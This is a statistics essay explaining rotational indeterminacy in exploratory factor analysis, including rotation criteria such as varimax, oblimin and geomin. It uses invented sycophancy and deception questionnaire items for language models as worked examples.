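# Rotational indeterminacy in exploratory factor analysis of AI self-report questionnaires

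## How questionnaire answers from language models become named factors

Exploratory factor analysis (EFA) explains the correlations among many items, such as the questions in a personality test, by a few unobserved variables called factors. The analyst does not decide in advance which items belong to which factor. Charles Spearman developed factor analysis to study intelligence tests, and personality psychologists later used it to arrive at the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Researchers now apply it to large language models. They ask a model to rate statements about its own behaviour, reduce the answers to a few factors, and name each factor after the statements most strongly associated with it. Rotational indeterminacy limits this procedure because infinitely many sets of factors reproduce the same correlations equally well,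 and different sets can suggest different names.

We can see where the names come from by following one invented item through the whole procedure. The item, "I agree with users even when I think they are wrong," targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

### From one answer to a table of correlations

A researcher sends the statement to a model with a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and asks for a single number. A model draws its replies from a probability distribution, so it may answer 2 one time and 3 the next. The researcher therefore repeats the question many times, each time in a new conversation. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked every item 30 times per model. In one item, similar to the invented one, the model rates the statement "I tend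 to express agreement rather than voice my objection" for situations where it disagrees with an opinion. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, instead put two human personality questionnaires, 102 statements in all, into one long prompt, so a model's early answers may have influenced its later ones.

Most questionnaires also contain reversed statements ("I tell users when I think they are wrong"). The researcher recodes these by subtracting the answer from 6, so that a high number has the same meaning across statements about the same trait. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues found in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) that some models agree with both a statement and its opposite. This tendency itself produces correlations between answers.

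The recoded answers go into a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. For every pair of columns, the researcher computes a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is high when respondents who rate one item highly also rate the other highly. Seven items yield 21 correlations, and 240 items yield 28,680. The factor analysis uses only this correlation matrix, not the average answers. A habit that all respondents share equally therefore doesn't affect the factors, because an item that everyone answers the same way cannot correlate with any other. In a study by Peereboom and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo answered "not at all like me" to every statement about sadistic cruelty in all 401 runs. They had to leave that model out of the factor analysis because its answers to items like these did not vary.

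### Who counts as a respondent

In a study of people, each row of data is a person, but in a study of language models the researcher has to decide what a row represents. The factors describe whatever kind of variation exists across those rows.

Each row of the data table can represent a whole model. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models. A factor from such a table describes how models differ. Even models from the same developer can score very differently. On the study's main dimension, for example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34.

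A row can also be a single run of one model. Peereboom and colleagues collected about 400 runs from each of three GPT models, to match a sample of 401 people, and varied the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) between 0 and 1. Factors from such a table describe how one model's answers vary around that model's average. Suppose that runs with a high rating on the invented item also tend to have a high rating on an item about flattery. This correlation gives no reason to think the model is more sycophantic than another. The design also assumes, as Peereboom and colleagues state, that a model resembles a population from which one can draw samples. If a model is more like one individual, repeated runs lack the variation in traits that the method needs.

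Other researchers create variation by assigning roles. Sühr and colleagues told models to answer as personas, with descriptions such as "I love to hike", and collected 100 completed questionnaires per setting. Without personas or a preset first answer, the answers varied too little for factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. When each row of data is a persona, a factor describes how the personas differ. Two items may then correlate because the model's training text links certain opinions with hikers or introverts, regardless of how the model behaves without a role. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which also used prompts to steer models, describes the resulting individual differences as not random enough for conventional factor analysis. It reports only an exploratory one, run "with great caution".

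*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports a separate factor analysis for each model, based on the model's ratings of itself on seven dimensions. The raters can also be people. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 participants in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. The resulting three factors (Uncritical Agreement, Obsequiousness and Excitement) describe readers' impressions of a chatbot, not the chatbot's reports about itself. Depending on the study, a "sycophancy" factor could therefore describe differences between models, variation within one model, or the impressions of human readers.

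### Loadings in a small example

EFA treats each answer as a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder. With two factors, and with answers on a standard scale,

answer = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + unique part.

A loading is the weight that links an item to a factor. An item's unique part is whatever it does not share with the other items, including random error. The table gives a solution with two uncorrelated factors for seven items. The items and numbers are invented.

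| Item | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Communality | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I agree with users even when I think they are wrong. | .70 | .25 | .55 | .45 |
| I give up a correct answer when a user objects. | .75 | .10 | .57 | .43 |
| I call a user's plan good without checking it. | .65 | .20 | .46 | .54 |
| I praise work that I judge to be weak. | .60 | .40 | .52 | .48 |
| I leave out facts that would weaken my answer. | .15 | .70 | .51 | .49 |
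| I give reasons that are not my real reasons. | .10 | .75 | .57 | .43 |
| I claim to have checked things that I have not checked. | .20 | .65 | .46 | .54 |

The communality of an item is the share of its variance that all the factors together explain. For the first item it is .70² + .25², or .55, and the uniqueness is the other .45. (Adding up squares like this works only when the factors are uncorrelated. When factors correlate, the loadings in such a table are usually pattern loadings, which hold the other factors constant, and the communality needs an extra term for the overlap.)

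The loadings also imply a correlation for every pair of items. For the first two items it is .70 × .75 + .25 × .10 = .55, and for the first and fifth it is .28. Analysts judge the fit of a solution by how close these implied correlations are to those in the data.

A cross-loading is a loading on a factor other than the item's main one. The item about praising weak work has a large cross-loading of .40 on Factor 2, so it does little to distinguish the two factors. Analysts prefer simple structure, a pattern in which each item loads on few factors and each factor has many loadings near zero. The textbook chapter *Factor Analysis and Principal Component Analysis* describes the ideal as a table of ones and zeros and adds that this occurs only in simulations. Good questionnaires can come fairly close. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper on a software package for factor analysis, includes a loading table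 for a 50-item Big Five inventory in which the first extraversion item loads .712 on one factor and below .05 on each of the other four.

### Three choices: extraction, number of factors, rotation

Between the correlation matrix and a loading table the analyst makes three decisions, which software tends to bundle into one command.

The extraction method is the rule for computing a first set of loadings. Principal axis factoring and minimum residual both find loadings that leave as little as possible of the correlations unexplained, and maximum likelihood finds the loadings that make the observed data most probable. Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis (PCA), for the same purpose, although it summarises all the variance of the items without setting aside the part unique to each item. Papers on language models do not always distinguish PCA from factor analysis.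 *LMLPA* (2024), a personality test for language models, uses the name exploratory factor analysis for a PCA with a varimax rotation. Plisiecki and colleagues used minimum residual for questionnaires with more complete sets of answers than items, and PCA for the rest.

The analyst also has to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis, a common aid, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data would. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) applied it to five language models' answers to the same survey on how students regulate their own learning. The suggested number of factors was four for Gemini, five for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMA. For GPT, a comparison of factor models ranked seven factors first, but the researchers chose six, partly because it was closer to the five that theory predicted. Peereboom and colleagues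 studied a questionnaire with six intended dimensions and used a different rule, based on the variance each successive factor explains. They found seven factors for both people and GPT-4, and five for GPT-3.5.

Rotation is the choice of axes. The two factors in the invented example can be drawn as a horizontal and a vertical axis, with each item as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. An analyst can turn the axes around the origin while the points stay where they are, which changes the items' loadings. Orthogonal rotation keeps the axes at right angles, so the factors stay uncorrelated, while oblique rotation lets the angle change and the factors correlate. Varimax, oblimin and geomin are rules for positioning the axes, each using a different formula to look for simple structure.

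Unlike the other two decisions, the choice of rotation doesn't affect how well the solution reproduces the correlations, which can be proved with a short piece of algebra. An analyst who keeps five factors instead of four can check how much the fit improves, and two extraction methods can also differ in fit.

### From loadings to a name

The software does not name the traits. The columns of the table in *semanticfa* are labeled MR4, MR1, MR3, MR2 and MR5, where MR stands for minimum residual. They are matched to extraversion, neuroticism and the other traits afterwards, using the items with the largest average loadings in each column. When there are no established traits to match, the analyst usually sets a cutoff for loadings and names each factor after reading the items that remain. Contreras kept items with a loading of at least .40 on their main factor and below .30 on every other. That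 rule removes the item about praising weak work from the invented table. The three remaining items on Factor 1 are about giving in to users and approving of their plans, so an analyst would probably call the factor "sycophancy". The three on Factor 2 are about hiding and misstating things, so "deception" would be an obvious name.

The direction of a factor is also arbitrary, since reversing all the signs in its column of loadings, along with the factor itself, does not change the fit. A "sycophancy" factor then becomes something like "frankness". An item can also end up under a heading nobody intended. In Contreras's study, the near-twin of the invented item was classed under sycophantic agreement in the item pool, but it loads −0.48 on a factor named "Responsiveness", so disagreeing with the statement counts as a sign of a responsive model.

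Names like these matter because readers take them as findings about the model. Peereboom and colleagues show how this can mislead, using a scale that already had a name. GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on "Sadistic Cruelty", but the runs with high cruelty scores also tended to have high scores on honesty and humility (a correlation of .40, against −.33 in people), and the answers failed the preliminary checks for a factor analysis. A reader who saw only the scale's name and the score might well conclude that the model is unsafe. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare such interpretations to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the device may return a number even though the robot has no pulse.

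New names can also mislead. Plisiecki and colleagues call their main component the "Pinocchio dimension", which people who know Pinocchio mostly for his growing nose could take for a measure of lying. The analysis supports a narrower interpretation, that the component partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experience and partly how socially desirable the statements are.

*Factor Analysis and Principal Component Analysis* advises readers to look at the items behind a factor rather than rely on its label. This is sound advice, but which items load highly depends on the rotation. If the analyst rotates the axes of the invented example by 45 degrees, all seven items load at .60 or more on one factor, and "general dishonesty" becomes its natural name. On the other factor, the items about pleasing users and the items about hiding things load with opposite signs. Neither factor is now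 simply "deception", although the correlations among the seven items have not changed.

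## Why every rotation fits the data equally well

The 45-degree turn in the seven-item example left the correlations unchanged because of a cancellation that works for any data and any angle.

Written for all items at once, the weighted sum behind a loading table is

x = Λf + e.

Here x is the column of one respondent's standardised answers, f holds that respondent's values on the factors, and e holds the unique parts. Λ (lambda) is the loading table, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. If the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and the unique parts are unrelated to the factors and to each other, the model implies the correlation matrix

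Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

The superscript ᵀ means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Multiplying Λ by Λᵀ calculates, for every pair of items, the same kind of sum that gave .55 for the first two items in the earlier table. Ψ (psi) has the uniquenesses on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so it doesn't affect the correlation between two different items.

An orthogonal rotation multiplies Λ by a square matrix T. The columns of T are the new axes, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, and for such a matrix TTᵀ = I, the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. The new loadings are ΛT, and they imply

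(ΛT)(ΛT)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛTTᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ = Σ.

The rotation matrix T cancels. It also cancels in the prediction for each respondent, because Λf = (ΛT)(Tᵀf). The change in the factor values exactly offsets the change in the loadings.

Even if five factors reproduce the observed correlations badly, each cell of the correlation matrix has the same error under every rotation. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras (2020), in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models*, describe the rotated solutions as "all equally good from a statistical perspective", a point they credit to Lawley and Maxwell (1962).

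### Six items in a plane

A smaller invented example makes the cancellation easy to check by hand. It has six items in three pairs:

- Sycophancy: "I agree with users even when I think they are wrong" and "I give up a correct answer when a user objects."
- Hidden disagreement: "I keep my disagreement with a user to myself" and "I do not let users notice my doubts about their plans."
- Deception: "I give reasons that are not my real reasons" and "I claim to have checked things that I have not checked."

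Each item can be drawn as an arrow of length .80 from the origin of a plane. The two sycophancy arrows point 25 degrees below the horizontal axis, the two hidden-disagreement arrows lie along it, and the two deception arrows point 25 degrees above it. The coordinates of the arrowheads are the unrotated loadings. Since .80 × cos 25° = .725 and .80 × sin 25° = .338, the loadings are (.725, −.338) for sycophancy, (.800, 0) for hidden disagreement and (.725, .338) for deception.

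The implied correlation between two items is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a sycophancy item and a deception item, that is .80 × .80 × cos 50°, or .41. This calculation doesn't depend on where the axes are, so rotating them leaves the correlation unchanged. *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) uses the same fact in one of its proofs, that orthogonal matrices leave inner products (the sums of products that give the correlations) unchanged.

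Turning both axes clockwise by 45 degrees changes the loadings to (.752, .274) for sycophancy, (.566, .566) for hidden disagreement and (.274, .752) for deception. The sycophancy–deception correlation stays at .41 (.725 × .725 − .338 × .338 before the turn, .752 × .274 + .274 × .752 after it). The communality of a sycophancy item stays at .64 (.725² + .338² before, .752² + .274² after). The other four items also keep a communality of .64.

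### Letting the factors correlate

An oblique rotation requires only that the columns of T have length 1 and that T be invertible, which rules out axes that coincide. In the notation of Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, the new loadings are Λ* = Λ(Tᵀ)⁻¹ and the correlations among the factors are Φ = TᵀT. The diagonal of Φ consists of ones because the axes have length 1. The model now implies Σ = Λ*ΦΛ*ᵀ + Ψ, and T cancels again:

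Λ(Tᵀ)⁻¹ (TᵀT) T⁻¹Λᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ.

Textbooks and papers write this differently. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) gives two conventions, one with loadings ΛT and one with the inverse used here. Under either convention, the factor correlations must change with the loadings. Fukasaku and colleagues write that A and AT yield the same covariance matrix for any invertible T, which is true only with that adjustment.

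An analyst could run one axis through the sycophancy arrows and the other through the deception arrows for the six items. The axes are 50 degrees apart, so the factors correlate at cos 50°, or .643. The sycophancy items load .80 on the first factor and zero on the second, the deception items do the reverse, and the hidden-disagreement items load .441 on both. The correlation between a sycophancy item and a deception item comes entirely from the correlation between the factors: .80 × .643 × .80 = .41.

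| | Unrotated | Axes turned by 45° | Oblique axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings, sycophancy items | .725, −.338 | .752, .274 | .800, 0 |
| Loadings, hidden-disagreement items | .800, 0 | .566, .566 | .441, .441 |
| Loadings, deception items | .725, .338 | .274, .752 | 0, .800 |
| Correlation between the factors | 0 | 0 | .643 |
| Sum of squared loadings, by factor | 3.38, .46 | 1.92, 1.92 | 1.67, 1.67 |
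| Communality of every item | .64 | .64 | .64 |
| Correlation, sycophancy with deception | .41 | .41 | .41 |
| Correlation, hidden disagreement with either | .58 | .58 | .58 |

The "unrotated" column also depends on a choice of axes. Software must fix the axes before it can compute any loadings, usually by a mathematical convention that makes the factors uncorrelated and ΛᵀΨ⁻¹Λ diagonal, with its entries in order of size. The first column satisfies this convention. *Pathophysiological Domains Underlying the Metabolic Syndrome* (2016), a medical application of factor analysis, calls these restrictions arbitrary, which is why analysts go on to rotate.

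### How much freedom there is

An orthogonal rotation of two factors has one free angle, and the number grows quickly with more factors. For m factors, the matrix T has m² entries. In an orthogonal rotation, m conditions set the lengths of the axes to 1 and m(m−1)/2 conditions keep each pair at right angles, which leaves m(m−1)/2 free angles, one for each pair of factors. In an oblique rotation only the m length conditions apply, which leaves m(m−1) free angles, m−1 for the direction of each axis.

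For five factors this gives 10 free angles in an orthogonal rotation and 20 in an oblique one. Contreras retained five factors from 240 items and used oblimin, an oblique method, so the correlations left 20 angles undetermined and the oblimin formula fixed them. Contreras also considered solutions with up to nine factors, and a nine-factor solution would have left 72 angles undetermined. Cui and Xu (2025), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, count m² necessary constraints, or 25 for five factors. The five extra constraints set the scale of each factor, which the unit variances already do here.

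Even after fixing every angle, an analyst can still reorder the factors and reverse their signs. Five factors have 120 possible orders and 32 combinations of signs, which gives 3,840 versions of the same solution. All of them have the same content, so Cui and Xu treat a solution as unique if only the order and signs of its factors are undetermined.

This leftover freedom causes problems when software combines many solutions. Bayesian estimation, for example, draws thousands of loading tables and averages them. If an item loads .75 in half of the draws and −.75 in the other half because the factor's sign is flipped, its average loading is zero, even though it loads strongly in every draw. Differences in angle between draws also distort the average. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras therefore rotate each draw with varimax, a standard orthogonal rule, and then search for the factor order and signs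 that align the draws.

### What stays and what changes

Rotation does not change any implied correlation, communality or uniqueness. It also preserves the total variance that the factors explain, which is 3.84 of 6 units in the example, or 64 per cent. (In the oblique column, the squared loadings add up to only 3.34, and the correlation between the factors contributes the other .50.) The factors also span the same space after rotation, which in the example is the plane containing the six arrows.

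Rotation also leaves fit indices unchanged, including those that penalise a model for its number of free parameters. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras give that number as p + pm − m(m−1)/2 for p items and m uncorrelated factors. The last term subtracts the free angles, because turning the axes cannot improve the fit. For the six items and two factors, the count is 6 + 12 − 1 = 17. An oblique solution adds one parameter, the correlation between the factors, but subtracts two free angles instead of one, so the count is still 17. Varimax and oblimin therefore give identical fit statistics on the same data with the same number of factors.

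Rotation changes the loadings, the correlations between the factors, and the variance each factor accounts for. In the unrotated solution, the first factor accounts for 56 per cent of the variance of the six items and the second for 8 per cent. After the 45-degree turn, each accounts for 32 per cent. The claim that the first factor explains most of what these answers have in common is therefore true only for some choices of axes.

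Rotation also changes the respondents' factor scores. Suppose an AI model scores 1 on both unrotated factors. After the rotation, its scores are 0 and 1.41. It has moved from above average to exactly average on the first factor, but its predicted answer to every item is unchanged. For a sycophancy item, the prediction is .725 − .338 = .39 before the rotation and .274 × 1.41 = .39 after it. Any ranking of models by their factor scores therefore depends on the rotation.

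### Where the proof stops

The algebra so far treats answers as continuous, but a model rating itself from 1 to 5 gives one of five numbers. For such data, some analysts use models in which the weighted sum of the factors, Λf, determines the probability of each answer. Cui and Xu show that the factors in these models can still be rotated without changing the fit. The factors influence the answers only through Λf, so a change of axes that preserves Λf also preserves the probability of every answer. *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis* (2020) likewise describes exploratory models for categorical answers as determined only up to an oblique rotation.

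A more serious limit is that the proof concerns only correlations, and a data table contains more than its correlations. Suppose two factors are independent and each follows a normal distribution. A plot of respondents' scores on the two factors is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. If the factors are independent but most respondents score near zero on each and a few score very high or very low, the plot looks more like a cross, with its arms along the factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) reviews the mathematical result that independent non-normal factors are not rotationally invariant, so their distribution can identify the axes. The result fails if two or more of the factors are normal. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) argues, against the conventional view, that varimax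 can recover the true axes if the factors have heavy-tailed distributions like those in the cross, a condition that analysts can examine in the data.

I would not say this refutes the equal-fit result.

Using the shape of the data cloud to choose a rotation requires the factors to be independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. An analysis of the correlation matrix discards the shape, so two rotations can have identical fit statistics even when the shape is evidence for one of them.

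### Scores that the loadings do not determine

Rotational indeterminacy is easy to confuse with factor-score indeterminacy, a separate problem that remains after the analyst has fixed the axes. The clearest case is a model with only one factor, which leaves nothing to rotate. Spearman explained the correlations among school tests by a single general intelligence factor, g. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) recounts that Wilson, in a review of Spearman's 1927 book, pointed out that several different constructed variables could all serve as g.

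Six answers are too few to determine eight unknowns, the two factors and six unique parts. An analyst can only predict each factor from the answers, and the prediction has less variance than the factor itself. Adding random numbers unrelated to the answers to make up the missing variance produces a variable that satisfies every requirement of the model. Reversing the sign of the random part produces another variable that satisfies them equally well.

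If ρ is the correlation between the prediction and the factor, the lowest possible correlation between two valid versions of the factor is 2ρ² − 1, a measure Louis Guttman introduced. When ρ² is .5, this minimum is zero, so two valid versions of the same factor can be uncorrelated. In the six-item example, ρ² is .73 for each factor after the 45-degree rotation, so the correlation between two versions of either factor could be as low as .46. For the second unrotated factor, which has only small loadings, the minimum is .12.

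Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, which an analyst can report like any other. Peeters replies that reporting the uncertainty does not remove it, and shows that it disappears only as the number of items that follow the model grows without limit. Adding items does not remove rotational indeterminacy, because T cancels however many rows Λ has.

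Contreras avoids random parts in the scores by averaging each model's answers to the items retained for a factor. The answers fully determine this average, but it is a proxy for the factor, and the choice of items depends on the rotated loadings.

### Fixed zeros in confirmatory models

In a confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher states in advance which items belong to which factor and fixes other loadings at zero. This can remove the freedom to rotate. *Structure Learning of Latent Factors via Clique Search on Correlation Thresholded Graphs* (2022) states formally that a rotation is admissible only if it preserves the implied correlations, the fixed zeros and the unit variances of the factors. With enough zeros in suitable places, the only admissible changes are sign reversals.

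In *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric*, Peeters (2019) works out how many loadings must be set to zero to fix the rotation. Each of the m columns needs at least m−1 zeros, and the items with those zeros must differ sufficiently in how they load on the other factors. For five correlated factors this means 20 zeros, one for each free angle. Peeters shows that the sign of each column is still undetermined until the researcher also fixes the sign of one loading in it, contrary to Karl Jöreskog's 1979 conjecture that the zero conditions make the solution completely unique.

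As Peeters notes, however, fixing a minimal set of zeros amounts to choosing one rotation of the exploratory solution. The fit stays the same, so the zeros do not test anything. In the six-item example, two zeros are enough. Fixing one sycophancy item at zero on the second factor and one deception item at zero on the first produces the oblique column of the table. Other pairs of zeros would produce other axes and reproduce the correlations just as well.

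Setting more loadings to zero than the minimum needed to fix the rotation can contradict the data. Suppose a researcher claims that the hidden-disagreement items load only on the sycophancy factor. Because the items within each pair correlate at .64, the hidden-disagreement items would then have to correlate with the deception items as strongly as the sycophancy items do. In the example the two correlations are .58 and .41, so the claim is wrong.

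Contreras reports both kinds of model for the second half of the questionnaire runs. Exploratory structural equation modelling, which normally lets every item load on every factor, gave a comparative fit index of .646, and a strict confirmatory model gave .528 (values near 1 indicate good fit). Rotating the exploratory model would leave its index unchanged. The strict model fixes many loadings at zero, and these restrictions tie it to particular axes and lower its index. If it had fitted well, an analyst could still have rotated its solution without losing fit by letting those loadings differ from zero. The argument for keeping its axes would have been that so many loadings can be zero on them at once, which is rarely true of randomly placed axes.

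## What varimax, oblimin and geomin each optimise

The idea of simple structure goes back to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who set out rules for it in 1947. For a table with m factors, Fukasaku and colleagues give them as follows:

1. Every item has a zero loading on at least one factor.
2. Every factor has at least m zero loadings.
3. For every pair of factors, several items load on one and not on the other.
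4. With four or more factors, every pair has several items that load on neither.
5. For every pair of factors, only a few items load on both.

In a five-factor table, an item can load on four factors and still satisfy rule 1. "Several" and "few" have no agreed value, so Fukasaku and colleagues had to put minimum numbers into rules 3 and 4 before they could prove anything about them. A stricter ideal, perfect simple structure, allows each item to load on at most one factor.

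Thurstone's generation rotated factors by eye. They plotted the items on two factors at a time, turned the axes until many points lay close to one of them, and went on to the next pair. This took training, and two analysts could settle on different axes. From the 1950s, formulas called rotation criteria replaced the drawings. A criterion scores the simplicity of the whole loading table as a single number, and a computer searches for the axes with the best score. Many researchers welcomed this as more objective, although the analyst still chooses the formula, and formulas differ in which of Thurstone's rules they emphasise.

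### Quartimax and varimax

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is the best-known criterion. Weide and Beauducel (2019), in *Varimax Rotation Based on Gradient Projection Is a Feasible Alternative to SPSS*, counted about 203,000 Google Scholar results for it, against 43,100 for promax and 39,500 for oblimin. It is easiest to understand by comparison with a simpler rule called quartimax, which maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all loadings:

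Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴

Here λᵢⱼ is the loading of item i on factor j. Because the loadings are raised to the fourth power, one large loading adds more to the sum than two medium ones with the same communality. An item with a communality of .64 adds .41 if it loads .80 on one factor and zero on the other, but only .20 if it loads .566 on both. Quartimax therefore simplifies each row of the table but sets no condition on the columns, so a table in which every item loads highly on the same factor can still get an excellent score.

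Varimax adds a condition on the columns. For p items it maximises

V = Σⱼ [ Σᵢ λᵢⱼ⁴ − (1/p)(Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)² ].

For each factor, the expression in square brackets is p times the variance of the squared loadings. This variance is large when a factor has some high loadings and many near zero, and it is zero when all items load equally.

Four invented items illustrate the difference. All four load .70 on a general factor. On the second factor, items A and B load .20 and items C and D load −.20. The table compares these axes with the same axes rotated by 45 degrees.

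| | General factor kept | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings, items A and B | .70, .20 | .64, .35 |
| Loadings, items C and D | .70, −.20 | .35, .64 |
| Quartimax (higher is better) | .967 | .719 |
| Varimax (higher is better) | 0 | .157 |

Quartimax keeps the general factor. Varimax splits it between two group factors, because the quartimax solution has equal squared loadings within each column and so gets the worst possible varimax score. All four items correlate at .45 or more, but an analyst who reads only the varimax table may not notice how much they have in common.

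Quartimax and varimax differ only in the weight ω that Fukasaku and colleagues put in front of the subtracted term in the varimax formula. Quartimax has ω = 0 and varimax has ω = 1. Equamax has ω = m/2, which favours factors of similar size more strongly. *A General Rotation Criterion and Its Use in Orthogonal Rotation* (Crawford and Ferguson, 1970) expresses the same rules as weighted sums of two measures, one of how complex the items are and one of how complex the factors are. This criterion also works for oblique rotation, so "CF-varimax" in a methods section can mean a solution with correlated factors, which ordinary varimax never produces.

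### Direct oblimin and promax

Since varimax keeps the factors uncorrelated, any overlap between two groups of items has to appear as cross-loadings, like the .35 in the example. Direct oblimin, which Jennrich and Sampson introduced in 1966, allows the overlap to appear as a correlation between the factors. It minimises

O = Σⱼ﹤ₖ [ Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ² − (γ/p)(Σᵢ λᵢⱼ²)(Σᵢ λᵢₖ²) ],

where the outer sum runs over every pair of factors j and k. The main term multiplies an item's squared loadings on the two factors. This product is zero if the item loads on only one of them, and large if it loads on both.

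More negative values of the parameter γ (gamma) generally make the factors less correlated, while positive values make them more correlated and can leave the formula without any minimum. Most analysts leave γ at zero, which removes the second term. This version is called quartimin, so "oblimin" in a paper usually means quartimin.

Quartimin is the oblique counterpart of quartimax. In an orthogonal rotation, an item's squared loadings add up to its communality h², so

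h⁴ = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ⁴ + 2 Σⱼ﹤ₖ λᵢⱼ²λᵢₖ².

The left side is fixed, so maximising the fourth powers is the same as minimising the products. The two rules behave differently only because quartimin can also change the angle between the axes.

For the four items, quartimin runs one axis through A and B and the other through C and D. Each item loads .73 on one factor and zero on the other, so the criterion reaches its minimum of zero, and the factors correlate at .85. The general factor now shows up only in the correlation between the factors, not in the loading table, and some papers don't report factor correlations.

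Promax starts from a varimax solution and raises its loadings to a power, usually the fourth, which shrinks small loadings much more than large ones. It then rotates the factors obliquely to match the resulting pattern as closely as possible.

### Geomin

Quartimin penalises an item for every pair of factors it loads on. That suits a questionnaire in which each item belongs to one trait. If some items really do reflect two traits, a rule that accepts this may give better axes. Geomin is such a rule. Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017), in *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation*, define it as the minimum of

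G = Σᵢ [ Πⱼ (λᵢⱼ² + ε) ]^(1/m),

where Π means that the terms for all m factors are multiplied together and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. Apart from ε, this is the geometric mean of an item's squared loadings, added up over all items. A geometric mean is zero as soon as one of its terms is zero, so a single zero loading makes an item cheap, whatever its other loadings are. This corresponds closely to Thurstone's first rule.

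The table gives the penalty for one item with three different sets of loadings on three factors. The squared loadings add up to .72 in each row.

| Loadings | Quartimin | Geomin, ε = .01 | Geomin, ε = .0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .85, 0, 0 | 0 | .042 | .002 |
| .60, .60, 0 | .130 | .111 | .023 |
| .49, .49, .49 | .173 | .250 | .240 |

Quartimin applies most of its penalty when an item loads on a second factor, whereas geomin applies most of it when the item loads on the third and has no zero loadings left. With ε at .0001, geomin penalises an item that loads on two of the three factors only slightly more than one that loads on a single factor.

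Without ε, the formula would often fail to determine the axes. Suppose three groups of items each load only on their own factor, and we rotate the axes of factors 1 and 2 within their plane. The items in groups 1 and 2 now load on both of these factors but still have a zero on factor 3, while the items in group 3 keep their zeros on factors 1 and 2. Every item therefore has at least one zero, so the sum is zero at any angle. With ε added, a second zero for an item lowers the sum further, so the sum depends on the angle.

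Adding ε also means the analyst has to choose its value. Hattori and colleagues note that ε has the same effect as raising a zero loading to .10 if ε is .01, or to .01 if ε is .0001. If ε is too large, it outweighs the nonzero loadings, and if it is too small, the formula again distinguishes poorly between solutions. They found .01 satisfactory in most situations.

### Kaiser normalisation and software defaults

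Items with high communalities have more influence on where the axes go, because most criteria work with fourth powers of the loadings. In quartimax, an item with a communality of .64 counts 16 times as much as one with .16. Kaiser normalisation removes this difference, so an item that shares very little with the others has as much influence as the item with the highest communality. The software divides each item's loadings by the square root of its communality, which gives every item's loading vector a length of 1. It then rotates the loadings and multiplies them by the same square roots to restore their original scale.

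In a simulation by Weide and Beauducel, changing the normalisation setting alone moved the axes. Their model has 24 items, 16 of which lie around a circle at 45-degree intervals. The arrows of eight of these items are slightly longer than those of the other eight (.60 against about .57). Without normalisation, varimax puts the axes through the longer arrows, whose items then load on a single component. With normalisation, each of the 16 items loads about .55 on one component and .23 on another. Normalisation makes the arrows equal in length, and for equal arrows at these intervals the varimax formula gives the same value at every angle, so nothing in the model supports the angle that the software returned.

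Real data are often less sensitive to normalisation. Weide and Beauducel also analysed a 17-item knowledge test taken by 397 people at a German school. They compared the solutions using Tucker's congruence coefficient (φ), the cosine similarity of two factors' loading vectors, which is 1 when the loadings are proportional. Normalised and non-normalised varimax agreed at φ = .998. Both recovered the test's three subject areas, and the interpretation did not change.

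Many users leave these choices to their software. In R, the built-in factanal function rotates with varimax by default, while the fa function in the widely used psych package defaults to oblimin. R's own varimax function applies Kaiser normalisation by default, but the GPArotation package, which offers many criteria, does not. Mplus, a commercial program, defaults to geomin, with an ε of .0001 for two factors, .001 for three and .01 for four or more, so adding a fourth factor also changes the rotation rule slightly. *Revised network loadings*, a methodological study, adopted the same three values. An author who reports only "oblimin" or "geomin" leaves out γ or ε, the normalisation and how the software searched for the solution.

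### How the software finds the axes, and where it can get stuck

There is usually no formula that gives the best axes directly for these criteria, so the software searches for them. For varimax, SPSS follows Kaiser's original procedure, which rotates one pair of factors at a time and cycles through all the pairs until the criterion stops improving. Gradient projection, the method in GPArotation, moves all the axes at once. It starts from a rotation matrix T and finds the direction in which a small change would improve the criterion most. After a step in that direction, the axes may no longer have length 1 or, in an orthogonal rotation, be at right angles, so the algorithm replaces them with nearby axes that meet these conditions. If the criterion has improved, the algorithm repeats from there. Otherwise it tries a shorter step.

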